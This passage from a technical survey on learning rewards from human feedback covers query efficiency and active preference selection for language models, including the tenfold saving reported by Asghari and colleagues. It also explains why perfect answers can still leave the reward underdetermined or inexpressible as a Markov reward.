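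Chen and colleagues also proved that learning from outcome scores can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step-by-step rewards. In their construction, the agent must find one hidden direction among many candidates in d dimensions (the construction allows more than 600 million when d = 100). The first step's reward rises with how close the guess is to the hidden direction, and the second step's reward falls by the same amount, so every wrong guess totals 2/3 on average, however close it is. Only the exact direction earns a bonus. With step-by-step rewards, the agent can tell whether it is getting closer, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough. With totals alone, it can only try the candidates one by one, and the number of episodes grows exponentially with d.

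The positive result is consistent with this, because each guess in the construction leads to a different state, so the coverability is at least the number of candidates. Outcome scores are therefore nearly as good as step-by-step scores when the environment is easy to cover. They can be far worse when the environment is vast and learning is feasible only because the step rewards follow a simple pattern, since adding up the rewards can erase that pattern. The advantage of checking every token in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's work is of the same kind.

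An agent that can restart from intermediate states can also produce step-by-step feedback from outcomes. It runs some policy several times after an action and compares the average outcome with that policy's average from the state where the action was taken. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding this difference, called the advantage, leads to the same best policy as the true reward. Rewarding the average outcome itself can lead to a worse policy. Each run has to be judged separately, so this suits automatic checkers better than human experts.

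### Training on scores or on differences between scores

A designer who has numerical ratings can still train the reward model on the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps, using data in which each prompt has several rated responses. A rating has a part that depends on the response and a part that depends only on the prompt. For example, a rater might give two responses to an easy question 9 and 7, and two responses to a hard question, with the same gap in quality, 5 and 3. Both differences are 2, so a model trained on differences does not have to learn how hard each question is.

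If the reward model is chosen from finitely many candidates, none of which can represent the prompt-only part, the error bound for training on scores contains a term that more data does not remove. Training on differences eliminates this term. For linear models, neither method is always better. When two responses to the same prompt have nearly the same features, their difference gives only a weak signal. If the prompt-only part is small, training on the scores themselves can give a more accurate model. This may help explain why, as Lee and colleagues note, neither comparisons nor numerical scores were consistently better in the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues.

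The bounds for finitely many candidates also contain a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. A thousand ratings spread over 500 prompts therefore reduce this term more than a thousand spread over 100.

### Bounds that depend on the particular problem

Most of these formulas describe the worst case, but many real sets of comparisons contain mostly easy pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proved a bound that adapts to the difficulty of the pairs. The agent must predict the better response in every pair on a fixed list.

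Standard methods ask about the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. Suppose the agent estimates one difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first is more uncertain, but the agent already knows which response in that pair is better. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its true difference, and spread the questions to make the largest ratio as small as possible. The true differences are unknown at first, so the algorithm approximates this plan as answers come in. The main term of the resulting bound on the number of answers is within a constant factor of the fewest any method could use, provided the differences are not too large.

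Most of the answers go to resolving near-ties. For a single pair under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 takes about 80 times as many answers to resolve as a difference of 1. An agent that only needs a good policy could skip most of these queries, since choosing the wrong response in that pair lowers its reward by just 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just identify the best one. That is a reasonable aim for a model that many people will reuse, but it makes their count of answers hard to compare with bounds on regret.

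The table leaves out constants, logarithms and some factors that depend on the size of the features and the length of the episode. In the table, d is the complexity of the functions the agent has to learn, which for linear rewards is about the number of features.

| Query | Main assumption | Answers grow as |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" for a state-action pair (Kong and Yang) | Margin Δ | H·d²/Δ² |
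| Comparison with a fixed reference (Wang and colleagues) | Known link function with slope at least α | d²/(α²g²) |
| Comparison of trajectories chosen in advance (Zhan and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry, linear reward | κ²d²/ε² |
| Comparison of two actions (Zhan and colleagues) | Expert foresees optimal play | κ²d²/ε², with a smaller κ |
| Total score of an episode (Efroni and colleagues) | Finite environment, known transitions | S²A²H²/ε² |
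| Total score of a recorded episode (Jia and colleagues) | Recordings cover all state-action pairs | H³·C·log M/ε² |
| Total score while exploring (Chen and colleagues) | Low coverability C | C·d·H³/ε² |
| Total score while exploring (Chen and colleagues) | Only a simple pattern in the step rewards | Exponential in d, in the worst case |
| Comparisons until every pair is ranked correctly (Zhao and Jun) | No exact ties | Largest value of (uncertainty ÷ difference)² |

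## How much does choosing queries save when training language models?

In the largest saving reported so far, a language model learned as much from fewer than 20,000 comparisons as one trained with the standard procedure learned from 200,000. Choosing which responses to compare accounts for only part of that saving, and in several other recent experiments it worked no better than choosing at random.

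The query protocol is simpler for language models than for robots when prompts are the states and whole responses are the actions. Many methods treat prompts as independent of each other, as Liu and colleagues note, so the agent has no transitions to learn. Generating extra responses takes only computing time, so the agent can write many and show the expert only two.

The theory gives little idea of how many answers are needed. Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. In typical models with 7 billion parameters, this layer receives d = 4,096 features. A bound that grows as d² starts at about 17 million comparisons, hundreds of times more than the experiments below used.

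### Fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000

The large saving comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of the language model Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from writing to mathematics, and processed them in batches of 64:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
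2. For every pair, 100 versions of the reward model predict the chance that the expert prefers one response to the other. The agent asks about the pair on which these predictions vary most.
3. The agent updates the reward model with the 64 choices.
4. It uses the reward model to improve the language model, then moves on to the next batch.

The 100 versions share one large network and differ only in small networks at the end, which add well under 5% to its size. Each version combines a fixed random network with a trained one. Training makes the versions' predictions similar for familiar kinds of response, but they still differ for unfamiliar kinds because of the random networks.

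As with information gain, a pair scores zero if all versions rate its two answers equally. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

A simulated expert made the choices. This expert was a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on human feedback. It answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. Asghari and colleagues measured success by the win rate, the average probability that the simulated expert prefers the trained model's response to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

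Offline training, the standard procedure, collects all its comparisons on responses from the original model, fits a reward model once, and then trains the language model. It needed more than 200,000 comparisons to reach the win rate that the new method reached with fewer than 20,000.

### Where the saving came from

Part of the saving comes from online updating. Offline training uses only comparisons between responses from the original model, which provide little information about the better responses the model produces later. Asghari and colleagues also tested two other versions. One restarted training every 400 batches. The other was online and updated both models after every batch, but queried a random pair from the 16 responses. According to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*'s reading of the published curves, both versions did better than offline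 training but worse than the full method. Choosing the pair therefore accounts for some of the tenfold saving, but not all of it.

Online updating does not explain all of the remaining difference either. The online versions trained the language model partly on the responses that the reward model rated highest and lowest out of 16, while the offline version used random pairs.

Part of the saving also comes from a small change to the training rule, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives a response an 80% chance of beating another, the response receives a training signal of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the other receives −0.3. With these signals, the win rate of online training rose at first and then fell sharply. Adding a small positive number to every signal prevented the fall. With 0.02, for example, the signals would be 0.32 and −0.28. Asghari and colleagues also avoided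 the fall by keeping an earlier version of the model or by training more slowly, but both gave lower win rates. The nudge may work because training can lower the logarithm of a response's probability without limit but cannot raise it above zero. The nudge contains no information from the expert, and saves answers only by keeping training stable long enough to benefit from them.

### The projected thousandfold gain

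Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million choices their method would match offline training on a billion. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted numbers. The curve equals one half at n = a and approaches 1 as n grows, faster if b is larger. They then looked up how many choices the offline curve needs to reach the same win rate.

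The projection is weak evidence for any particular gain at a billion choices. That is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, so small errors in b greatly change the projected gain. The two reported gains, tenfold at 20,000 choices and a thousandfold at a million, imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 1. But when both models answer a simple prompt equally well, the simulator prefers each half the time, so the true win-rate curves must level off below 1.

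The measured tenfold gain has a different limitation: the same simulator supplied the choices and judged the result. The win rate therefore measures how well the language model learned the simulator's preferences, including any that people do not share. Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator is so much larger than Gemma that its choices are complex enough to resemble human ones, but it is still a single expert with fixed standards. Choosing questions gave no advantage when Preference EKF was tested with crowdsourced answers, which mixed many people's preferences.

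### Earlier methods saved less

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of two to five. Their group's previous study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), also used a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, and reported high performance with far fewer queries. But that study improved only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

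Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the agent decide for each pair of responses whether to ask at all. It asks only if its uncertainty about the difference in reward exceeds a threshold. Every answer reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so only a limited number of pairs can exceed the threshold. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, they proved that about

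d² / g²

answers are enough, however many prompts arrive. Here g is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. The bound for an earlier algorithm, AURORA, also contained the cube of the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for text. However, g has the same weakness as Kong and Yang's margin. Moving one comma in the best response probably lowers its reward by a tiny amount, which makes g tiny and the bound enormous.

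For their experiments, Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response as having a high reward if the trained model makes it much more probable than the original model did. The agent went through 62,000 recorded pairs of responses and asked for the expert's choice when the two rewards differed by less than 1.5. Otherwise, it trained on its own prediction as if it were the expert's choice. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

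| Training | Answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active, using its own predictions for the other pairs | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active, skipping the other pairs | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

The active method did slightly better than ordinary DPO while using about half as many answers. But ordinary DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 answers, so stopping it early would have saved nearly as many answers. When the agent skipped the pairs it was sure about without training on its own predictions for them, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO stopped early, despite using more answers. The gain therefore came from training on those predictions, not from choosing better questions.

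The gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The active method scored 45.5 on it, and ordinary DPO scored 41.9. On the other five benchmarks, the active method averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO averaged 62.0.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares chosen and random questions when both concern new responses from the current model. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained with an online version of DPO. The selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. The table shows win rates against the original model for models trained for harmlessness, averaged over three runs. The experts were a strong reward model (Skywork) and a language model (GPT-5-mini).

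| Model | Skywork, random | Skywork, chosen | GPT-5-mini, random | GPT-5-mini, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Choosing questions also made each round of questions and training take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already so relevant that it can learn something from almost any pair.

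Choosing the questions did help when training was fragile. With a weak reward model as the expert, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 percentage points on general benchmarks when the questions were random, but only 0.4 when they were chosen. The average loss with random questions was large because some of those runs collapsed. Win rates could hide such a collapse. In one experiment, Gemma-2B's win rate rose above 70% while its responses became shorter, until all 16 sampled responses were empty. The expert that supplied the training labels also computed the win rate, as in the work of Asghari and colleagues.

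The two groups' results are compatible. The tenfold gain is relative to offline training, while Oh and colleagues' random-choice baseline also used online responses. The selection rules also differ. Asghari and colleagues measure disagreement among reward models, which an answer can reduce. Oh and colleagues use the language model's own probabilities, which can be spread out simply because a prompt allows many good responses. They tested only this rule, so their result does not show that disagreement among reward models would also fail.

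Researchers disagree on whether to ask about pairs of responses with large or small differences in quality. Ji and colleagues ask when the predicted difference is small, and Oh and colleagues ask when it is large. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for building preference datasets, adds two rules that favour large differences. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences and broad coverage of different kinds of response.

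A simple case shows why comparing moderately different responses can be most informative. Suppose two responses differ only in politeness, and the agent wants to know how much the expert values it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to x² · p · (1 − p), where x is the difference in reward and p is the chance that the expert picks the better response. This gives 0.0025 for x = 0.1, 0.42 for x = 2 and 0.02 for x = 8. The expert's choice between nearly identical responses reveals little about how much they value politeness, and the agent can already predict their choice between very different ones.

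The savings also depend on the quality of the answers and on the model being trained. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that selection methods will perform about equally on very noisy data. It also found that two language models trained on the same three sets of chosen comparisons performed very differently, so questions chosen for one model may not suit another.

### Buying answers to checkable problems

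For mathematics problems, the expert supplies the correct final answer, called a label. A program can then check every response the model writes to that problem against the label, so one label provides many rewards. The agent has to choose which problems to ask the expert to label.

A model's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which problems to train it on. In *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on a random tenth of the problems in the MATH dataset scored 31.0%, compared with 33.2% when trained on all of them. Five other methods of choosing the tenth, based on uncertain responses, variety among problems or a language model's recommendations, scored between 30.4% and 31.1%. Yi and colleagues attribute this to correct responses to which the model gave a low probability, which cause very large and unstable training updates. Their own method favours problems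 where the model is confident when right and unsure when wrong, and it matches training on the full dataset with 30% of the data. Choosing these problems requires knowing which responses are correct, so the method saves training time but not labels.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose which problems to label before seeing their labels. If a problem has no label, the model can treat the most common answer among its responses as correct. Training on these majority answers works at first and then collapses, because wrong majorities are rewarded and become more common. Requesting labels for the problems the model is uncertain about misses the most harmful cases, where its responses confidently agree on a wrong answer.

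In this method, a label's value is how much it would change the training signals. Suppose six of eight responses give the answer 12 and two give 15. The usual way to compute each response's signal is to subtract the average reward from its reward and divide by the standard deviation. If 12 is treated as correct, the six responses receive 0.58 each and the two receive −1.73. A label confirming 12 changes nothing. If the label is 15, every sign flips, and the distance between the old and new lists of signals is 5.7. If neither answer is right, the correct signals are all zero and the distance is 2.8.

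The agent cannot calculate this distance without the label, so their method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activity, the lengths of the responses and the spread of answers. CARE keeps the majority answers that look reliable, requests labels where it predicts a large change, and discards the remaining problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with labels for 20% of the problems unless stated otherwise.

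| Labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random problems | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Largest true change in signals | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE did better than choosing by the true change, which requires all the labels. The other methods kept every majority answer for the unlabelled problems, including the wrong ones, while CARE discarded many of them. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained the other methods only on the requested labels, their scores improved, and CARE outperformed most but not all of them. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful answers rather than from choosing which labels to request.

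## What can even perfect answers not specify?

Even if the agent could ask any number of questions and the expert always answered by the assumed rule, the agent could still fail to learn the correct reward for two reasons. Several rewards may produce the same answers, in which case the agent cannot tell which one is correct. And some goals do not correspond to any reward of the usual kind, so there is no correct reward to find.

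### Rewards that produce the same answers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort all possible rewards into groups. Two rewards belong to the same group if an expert with either one would answer every question of a given type in the same way or, if the expert is noisy, give each answer with the same probability. With unlimited answers, the agent can identify the group that contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

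This ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group leads to the same decision. Let f(R) be the answers that reward R produces and g(R) the decision it leads to, such as a choice of policy. The answers are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). For example, comparing the food robot's two routes cannot distinguish a reward of 2 for the cherry from a reward of −2. Both rewards lead to the same choice of route, so the robot can choose without determining which is right. It would have to determine this if it could also leave the cherry behind.

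If an agent can compute one set of answers from another, the computed set cannot narrow down the reward function any further than the original does. For example, a perfect ranking of some trajectories cannot reveal more about the reward function than their exact returns, because the returns determine the ranking.

### Potential shaping

The most important ambiguity in complete trajectories is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

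R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. States where the task ends must have a potential of 0.

Suppose a robot starts in the hall of a house whose only other room is a kitchen. At each step it can stay or change rooms, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The hall has a potential of 0 and the kitchen has a potential of 10.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
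|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 1 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 2 | 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

The robot gets the original reward for being in the kitchen, but it gets the shaped reward mostly for entering. Yet both rewards give a return of 10 for staying in the hall forever and 18 for going straight to the kitchen and staying there. The returns match because each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and the following step subtracts it. Over an endless trajectory, this leaves only the potential of the starting state, which is 0 here.

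Shaping therefore never changes which policy is best, even in other environments, as long as the discount factor is the same. With γ = 0.4 instead of 0.9, staying in the hall would be better under the original reward (1.67 against 1.33), but the kitchen would be better under the shaped reward in the table (9.67 against 1.67).

If the expert gives the exact return of every complete trajectory, the agent learns the reward up to shaping that leaves the starting states at potential 0, but it learns nothing about transitions it can never reach from a starting state. Exact scores for one-step clips determine more, because they give the reward of every possible transition. For example, a one-step clip of the robot entering the kitchen scores 0 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped one.

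Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model are almost as informative as exact scores. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave one further constant undetermined, because they depend only on the difference between two returns. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. In their proof, the expert compares a one-step clip with an empty clip, whose return is 0. The step's reward then follows directly from how often the expert prefers the one-step clip.

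In practice, researchers don't ask people to compare a clip with nothing, and Christiano and colleagues compared clips of similar length. If all clips have the same number of steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises all their returns equally, so the answers stay the same. The added reward doesn't change which behavior is best in a task that never ends, but if the task ends when the robot reaches a goal, it can give the robot a higher return for never reaching it.

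### Why a consistent expert can reveal less than a noisy one

Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or lose it. The expert values these outcomes at 3, v and 0, where v is either 1 or 2. If the robot takes the slow route, it always delivers late. If it takes the shortcut, it has a 50% chance of delivering on time and otherwise loses the parcel. The shortcut is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should take it if v is 1 and take the slow route if v is 2.

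An expert who never errs ranks on time above late and late above lost in both cases, so repeating the three comparisons adds no information. A Bradley–Terry expert sometimes errs, and how often it errs on a comparison shows how far apart the two outcomes are in reward.

| Comparison | Bradley–Terry, v = 1 | Bradley–Terry, v = 2 | Never errs, either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late preferred to lost | 73% | 88% | 100% |
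| On time preferred to late | 88% | 73% | 100% |

A ranking leaves out the distances between outcomes, as in Wang and colleagues' result about perfectly consistent experts. Skalse and colleagues stress that noise helps reveal these distances only if it has the right form. An expert with a 10% chance of error on every question, however easy, would produce 90% in every row of the table for both values of v, so the answers would reveal no more than the ranking.

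The designer can still get the missing information by asking a consistent expert directly about the gamble between an on-time delivery and a lost parcel. Skalse and colleagues proved that consistent choices between all such gambles on complete trajectories determine the reward except for shaping, a positive scale factor and the rewards on unreachable transitions. None of these affects which policy is best in the environment where the agent learned.

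Longer clips can have the same effect as gambles. Without discounting, two late deliveries are worth 2 in total if v is 1 and 4 if v is 2, while one on-time delivery and one lost parcel are worth 3, so the expert's choice between these two clips reveals v. But the environment has to allow such sequences. Skalse and colleagues give one environment where noiseless comparisons of clips determine the reward up to a scale factor, and another where the comparisons cannot rule out any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero.

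*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) helps explain this difference. It proves that if γ is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So a ranking fails to determine the relative distances between returns only because the environment makes some sequences impossible. An expert could supply the missing information by ranking the impossible sequences too, although a person may find these hard to judge.

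The distances don't matter if nothing is random, because an agent that knows exactly which trajectory each policy will produce only has to choose the policy whose trajectory ranks highest.

| Unlimited answers of this type | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of clips | Impossible transitions |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at the start; unreachable transitions |
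| Bradley–Terry comparisons of clips of any length | Impossible transitions |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | Scale and impossible transitions; in some environments, also the distances between rewards |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least scale, shaping and unreachable transitions; the full list is unknown |
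| Noiseless choices between gambles on complete trajectories | Scale, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and unreachable transitions |

The table assumes unlimited data, so it does not show which type of answer is most informative within a budget, a question covered in an earlier section. It also assumes the noise level in the Bradley–Terry model is known. If the noise level is unknown, the comparisons determine the reward only up to a scale factor, which does not change the best policy.

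### When the environment changes

An agent may learn its reward in a simulator and then use it in the real world, where the same actions have different effects. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for some types of answer, a reward that was perfect in the first environment can be nearly arbitrary in the second.

Suppose the expert never sees what happened to the parcel. Instead, the expert rates the action "take the short cut" by its average result, which is 1.5. Let x be the reward for taking the short cut and arriving on time, and y the reward for taking it and losing the parcel. The rating tells the agent only that

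0.5x + 0.5y = 1.5.

The true values are x = 3 and y = 0, but x = 0 and y = 3 fit equally well. Learning the second pair instead has no effect as long as the short cut succeeds half the time. If the road improves and the short cut succeeds 90% of the time, its true value rises to 2.7, but the learned reward gives it a value of 0.3.

The values x = 124.6 and y = −121.6 also fit the rating, and they make the short cut worth about 100 on the improved road. For any other value of the short cut on that road, some x and y produce it and still fit the rating, because the old and new success rates give two different equations in x and y, and two such equations always have a solution. The theorem extends this to every state-action pair whose possible results have different probabilities in the two environments. For any values assigned to those pairs, some reward fits all the original answers and produces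 exactly those values in the new environment.

The theorem does not limit how large the rewards may be, and much of the harm from a small change in the environment comes from extreme rewards. If the agent knew that x and y both lie between 0 and 3, a success rate of 51% would limit the value of the short cut to between 1.47 and 1.53, while a success rate of 90% would limit it only to between 0.3 and 2.7. Knowing the range of the reward therefore protects against small changes in the environment, but much less against large ones.

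The result applies to any answers that depend only on how good each action is on average. Demonstrations are of this type, because the expert chooses actions by their expected results. So are the comparisons of two actions that Zhan and colleagues propose, which require the expert to foresee what would happen under optimal play. Clips that show the outcome are not affected. Rating one on-time delivery and one lost parcel separately gives both x and y, so the agent can work out the value of the short cut for any success rate. A reward learned from Zhan and colleagues' format may therefore be less reliable in a new environment than one learned from such clips.

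This ambiguity also requires a reward that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the agent has one number to learn for the short cut, and the rating determines it. This helps if the expert cares about the action itself. But the courier's expert cares about the parcel, so the agent would learn a reward of 1.5 for the short cut and would still use 1.5 on the improved road, where the correct value is 2.7.

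Skalse and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of answers, or answers from several environments. If the expert rated the short cut at both success rates, the two ratings would determine x and y. With ten possible outcomes, the agent would need ratings under at least ten sets of probabilities. Neither approach helps with states the agent could not reach in any environment where it asked questions.

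### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Everything so far assumes that a true reward exists and is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, action and next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start instead from what a person wants the agent to do, and ask whether any Markov reward would make that the best behaviour.

Suppose a robot paints two doors, each either red or blue, and the owner wants them to be different colours. The state says which door the robot is facing but not how it painted the other one. The robot's total reward is then the reward for the first door plus the reward for the second. The two acceptable results are red–blue and blue–red, and the two unacceptable ones are red–red and blue–blue. But

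return(red–blue) + return(blue–red) = return(red–red) + return(blue–blue),

because both sides add up the same four rewards. The acceptable results therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not change this, since it reduces the second door's reward equally on both sides. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this problem to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Another of their examples is a robot that may move in any direction across a grid, provided that it always keeps to the same one. Its position does not show which direction it chose earlier.

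More answers do not help the painting robot. If the owner consistently prefers the colours to differ, the Bradley–Terry fit with a Markov reward gives all four results the same return and predicts an even split for every comparison. This failure can be detected from the data, because the owner's answers are consistent but the model predicts them no better than chance. The ambiguity about the short cut could not be detected this way, because the wrong reward fitted every answer perfectly.

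To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and declared a random set of policies acceptable. For each setting, they sampled 200 such sets and computed whether a Markov reward could express each one. The share of sets that could be expressed was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

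These shares depend heavily on what "express" means. Under the stricter of the two criteria, the acceptable policies must all be exactly optimal and every other policy must be worse. A pair of acceptable policies that differ in several reachable states can hardly ever meet this criterion, because if both are optimal, so is any policy that copies the first in some of those states and the second in the others. With four reachable states and three actions, only 8 of the 80 possible partners of a given policy differ from it in just one state. The other criterion lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is better than every unacceptable one, and Markov rewards expressed more tasks under it. Random sets of policies are unlikely to resemble what people want, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare but doesn't estimate how often real goals are inexpressible.

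If the designer knows the environment and the acceptable policies, an efficient algorithm can determine whether a suitable reward exists. It computes how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, and does the same for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A linear program then searches for a reward that ranks the first group above the second by the widest possible gap. If the gap is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task. An agent that learns from queries lacks the list of acceptable policies, so it cannot run this test before it queries the expert.

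### Several objectives and attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate studied goals that combine several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

Suppose the courier can make four deliveries a day, either all to Ana or all to Ben, and the owner wants the worse-off customer to receive as many as possible on average. Always serving one customer gives the other nothing. Tossing a coin each morning gives each customer an average of two deliveries a day, so the owner prefers the coin toss. A weighted sum cannot express this preference, because the value it gives the coin toss is the average of the values of serving only Ana and serving only Ben, which can never be higher than both. The same theorem rules out almost all goals that maximise one reward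 subject to a minimum level of another, or that use the second reward only to break ties in the first.

Attitudes to risk cause a different difficulty. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second earns more on average, but many people would choose the first. Economists describe such a person as maximising the average of a function that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. The sure 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66.

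Replacing each reward with its square root would not work over several steps, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. If the person has already earned 100, the sure 5 brings the value to 10.25 and the gamble brings it to 10.27, so the gamble is now better. The right action depends on past earnings, which a Markov reward cannot take into account unless they are part of the state. More generally, taking the square root of the returns preserves their order but does more than rescale them and add a constant. The theorem about ranking every conceivable sequence therefore implies that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has these square roots as its returns.

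Skalse and Abate point out an exception for tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached in only one way and the reward comes at the end. The final state then determines the whole trajectory, so its reward can be any function of the original return. Text generation has this shape if the state is the whole text so far. Markov rewards can therefore express more about a single language model response than about a robot's trajectory.

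Some goals concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the charger". A designer who knows the building's layout can list the states from which the robot can still return and penalise the others. The list would be different in a building with different doors, and no single Markov reward ranks policies correctly in every environment. Clips can also fail to show whether the robot can return, since two may look identical even though a door has locked behind the robot in one of them.

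These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly. A Markov reward can always make just one particular deterministic policy optimal, for example by giving 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for any other. But the designer would already need to know the policy to write such a reward. Skalse and Abate also argue that training rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

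### Rewards with memory

A reward that depends on the whole history could easily handle the two doors by giving 1 for the second door if its colour differs from the first door's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly when such a reward exists and when a Markov reward is enough. The hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that maximising the expected sum of a reward can describe all goals.

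They begin with four standard conditions on a person's preferences between histories and between gambles on histories:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B remains if the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

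The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meeting these conditions are equivalent to maximising the average of some utility u over histories. A reward over histories then always exists. The reward for each step is the amount by which it raises u:

r(step, given history) = u(history with the step added) − u(history).

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take any first step t and any two continuations, A and B. The preference for A over B after t must be γ(t) times as strong as it would be without t, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A first step may therefore weaken later preferences but not reverse them. They proved that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward r satisfies

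u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step, so it can express more goals than the constant γ used in most work on reward queries. The owner of the two doors violates the fifth condition because they prefer the second door blue if the first is red, and red if the first is blue. The person who takes the sure 5 when poor and the gamble when rich also violates it.

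| Goal | Condition it breaks | What could express it |
|---|---|---|
| Two doors of different colours | Temporal γ-indifference | A reward that remembers the first colour |
| Highest average square root of total earnings | Temporal γ-indifference | A reward that remembers earnings so far |
| Most deliveries on average for the worse-off customer | Independence | A separate reward for each customer |
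| Highest speed with a minimum average level of safety | Independence and continuity | Separate rewards for speed and safety |

Memory resolves the first two rows, but it can make learning much harder. With two actions and 20 steps, an agent can choose among about a million sequences of actions, and if their values were unrelated, it would need answers about each one. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general rewards over histories are a reasonable target for learning. A short summary of the past, such as one colour or one running total, is often enough, but the designer then has to guess which summary matters before the agent asks its questions.

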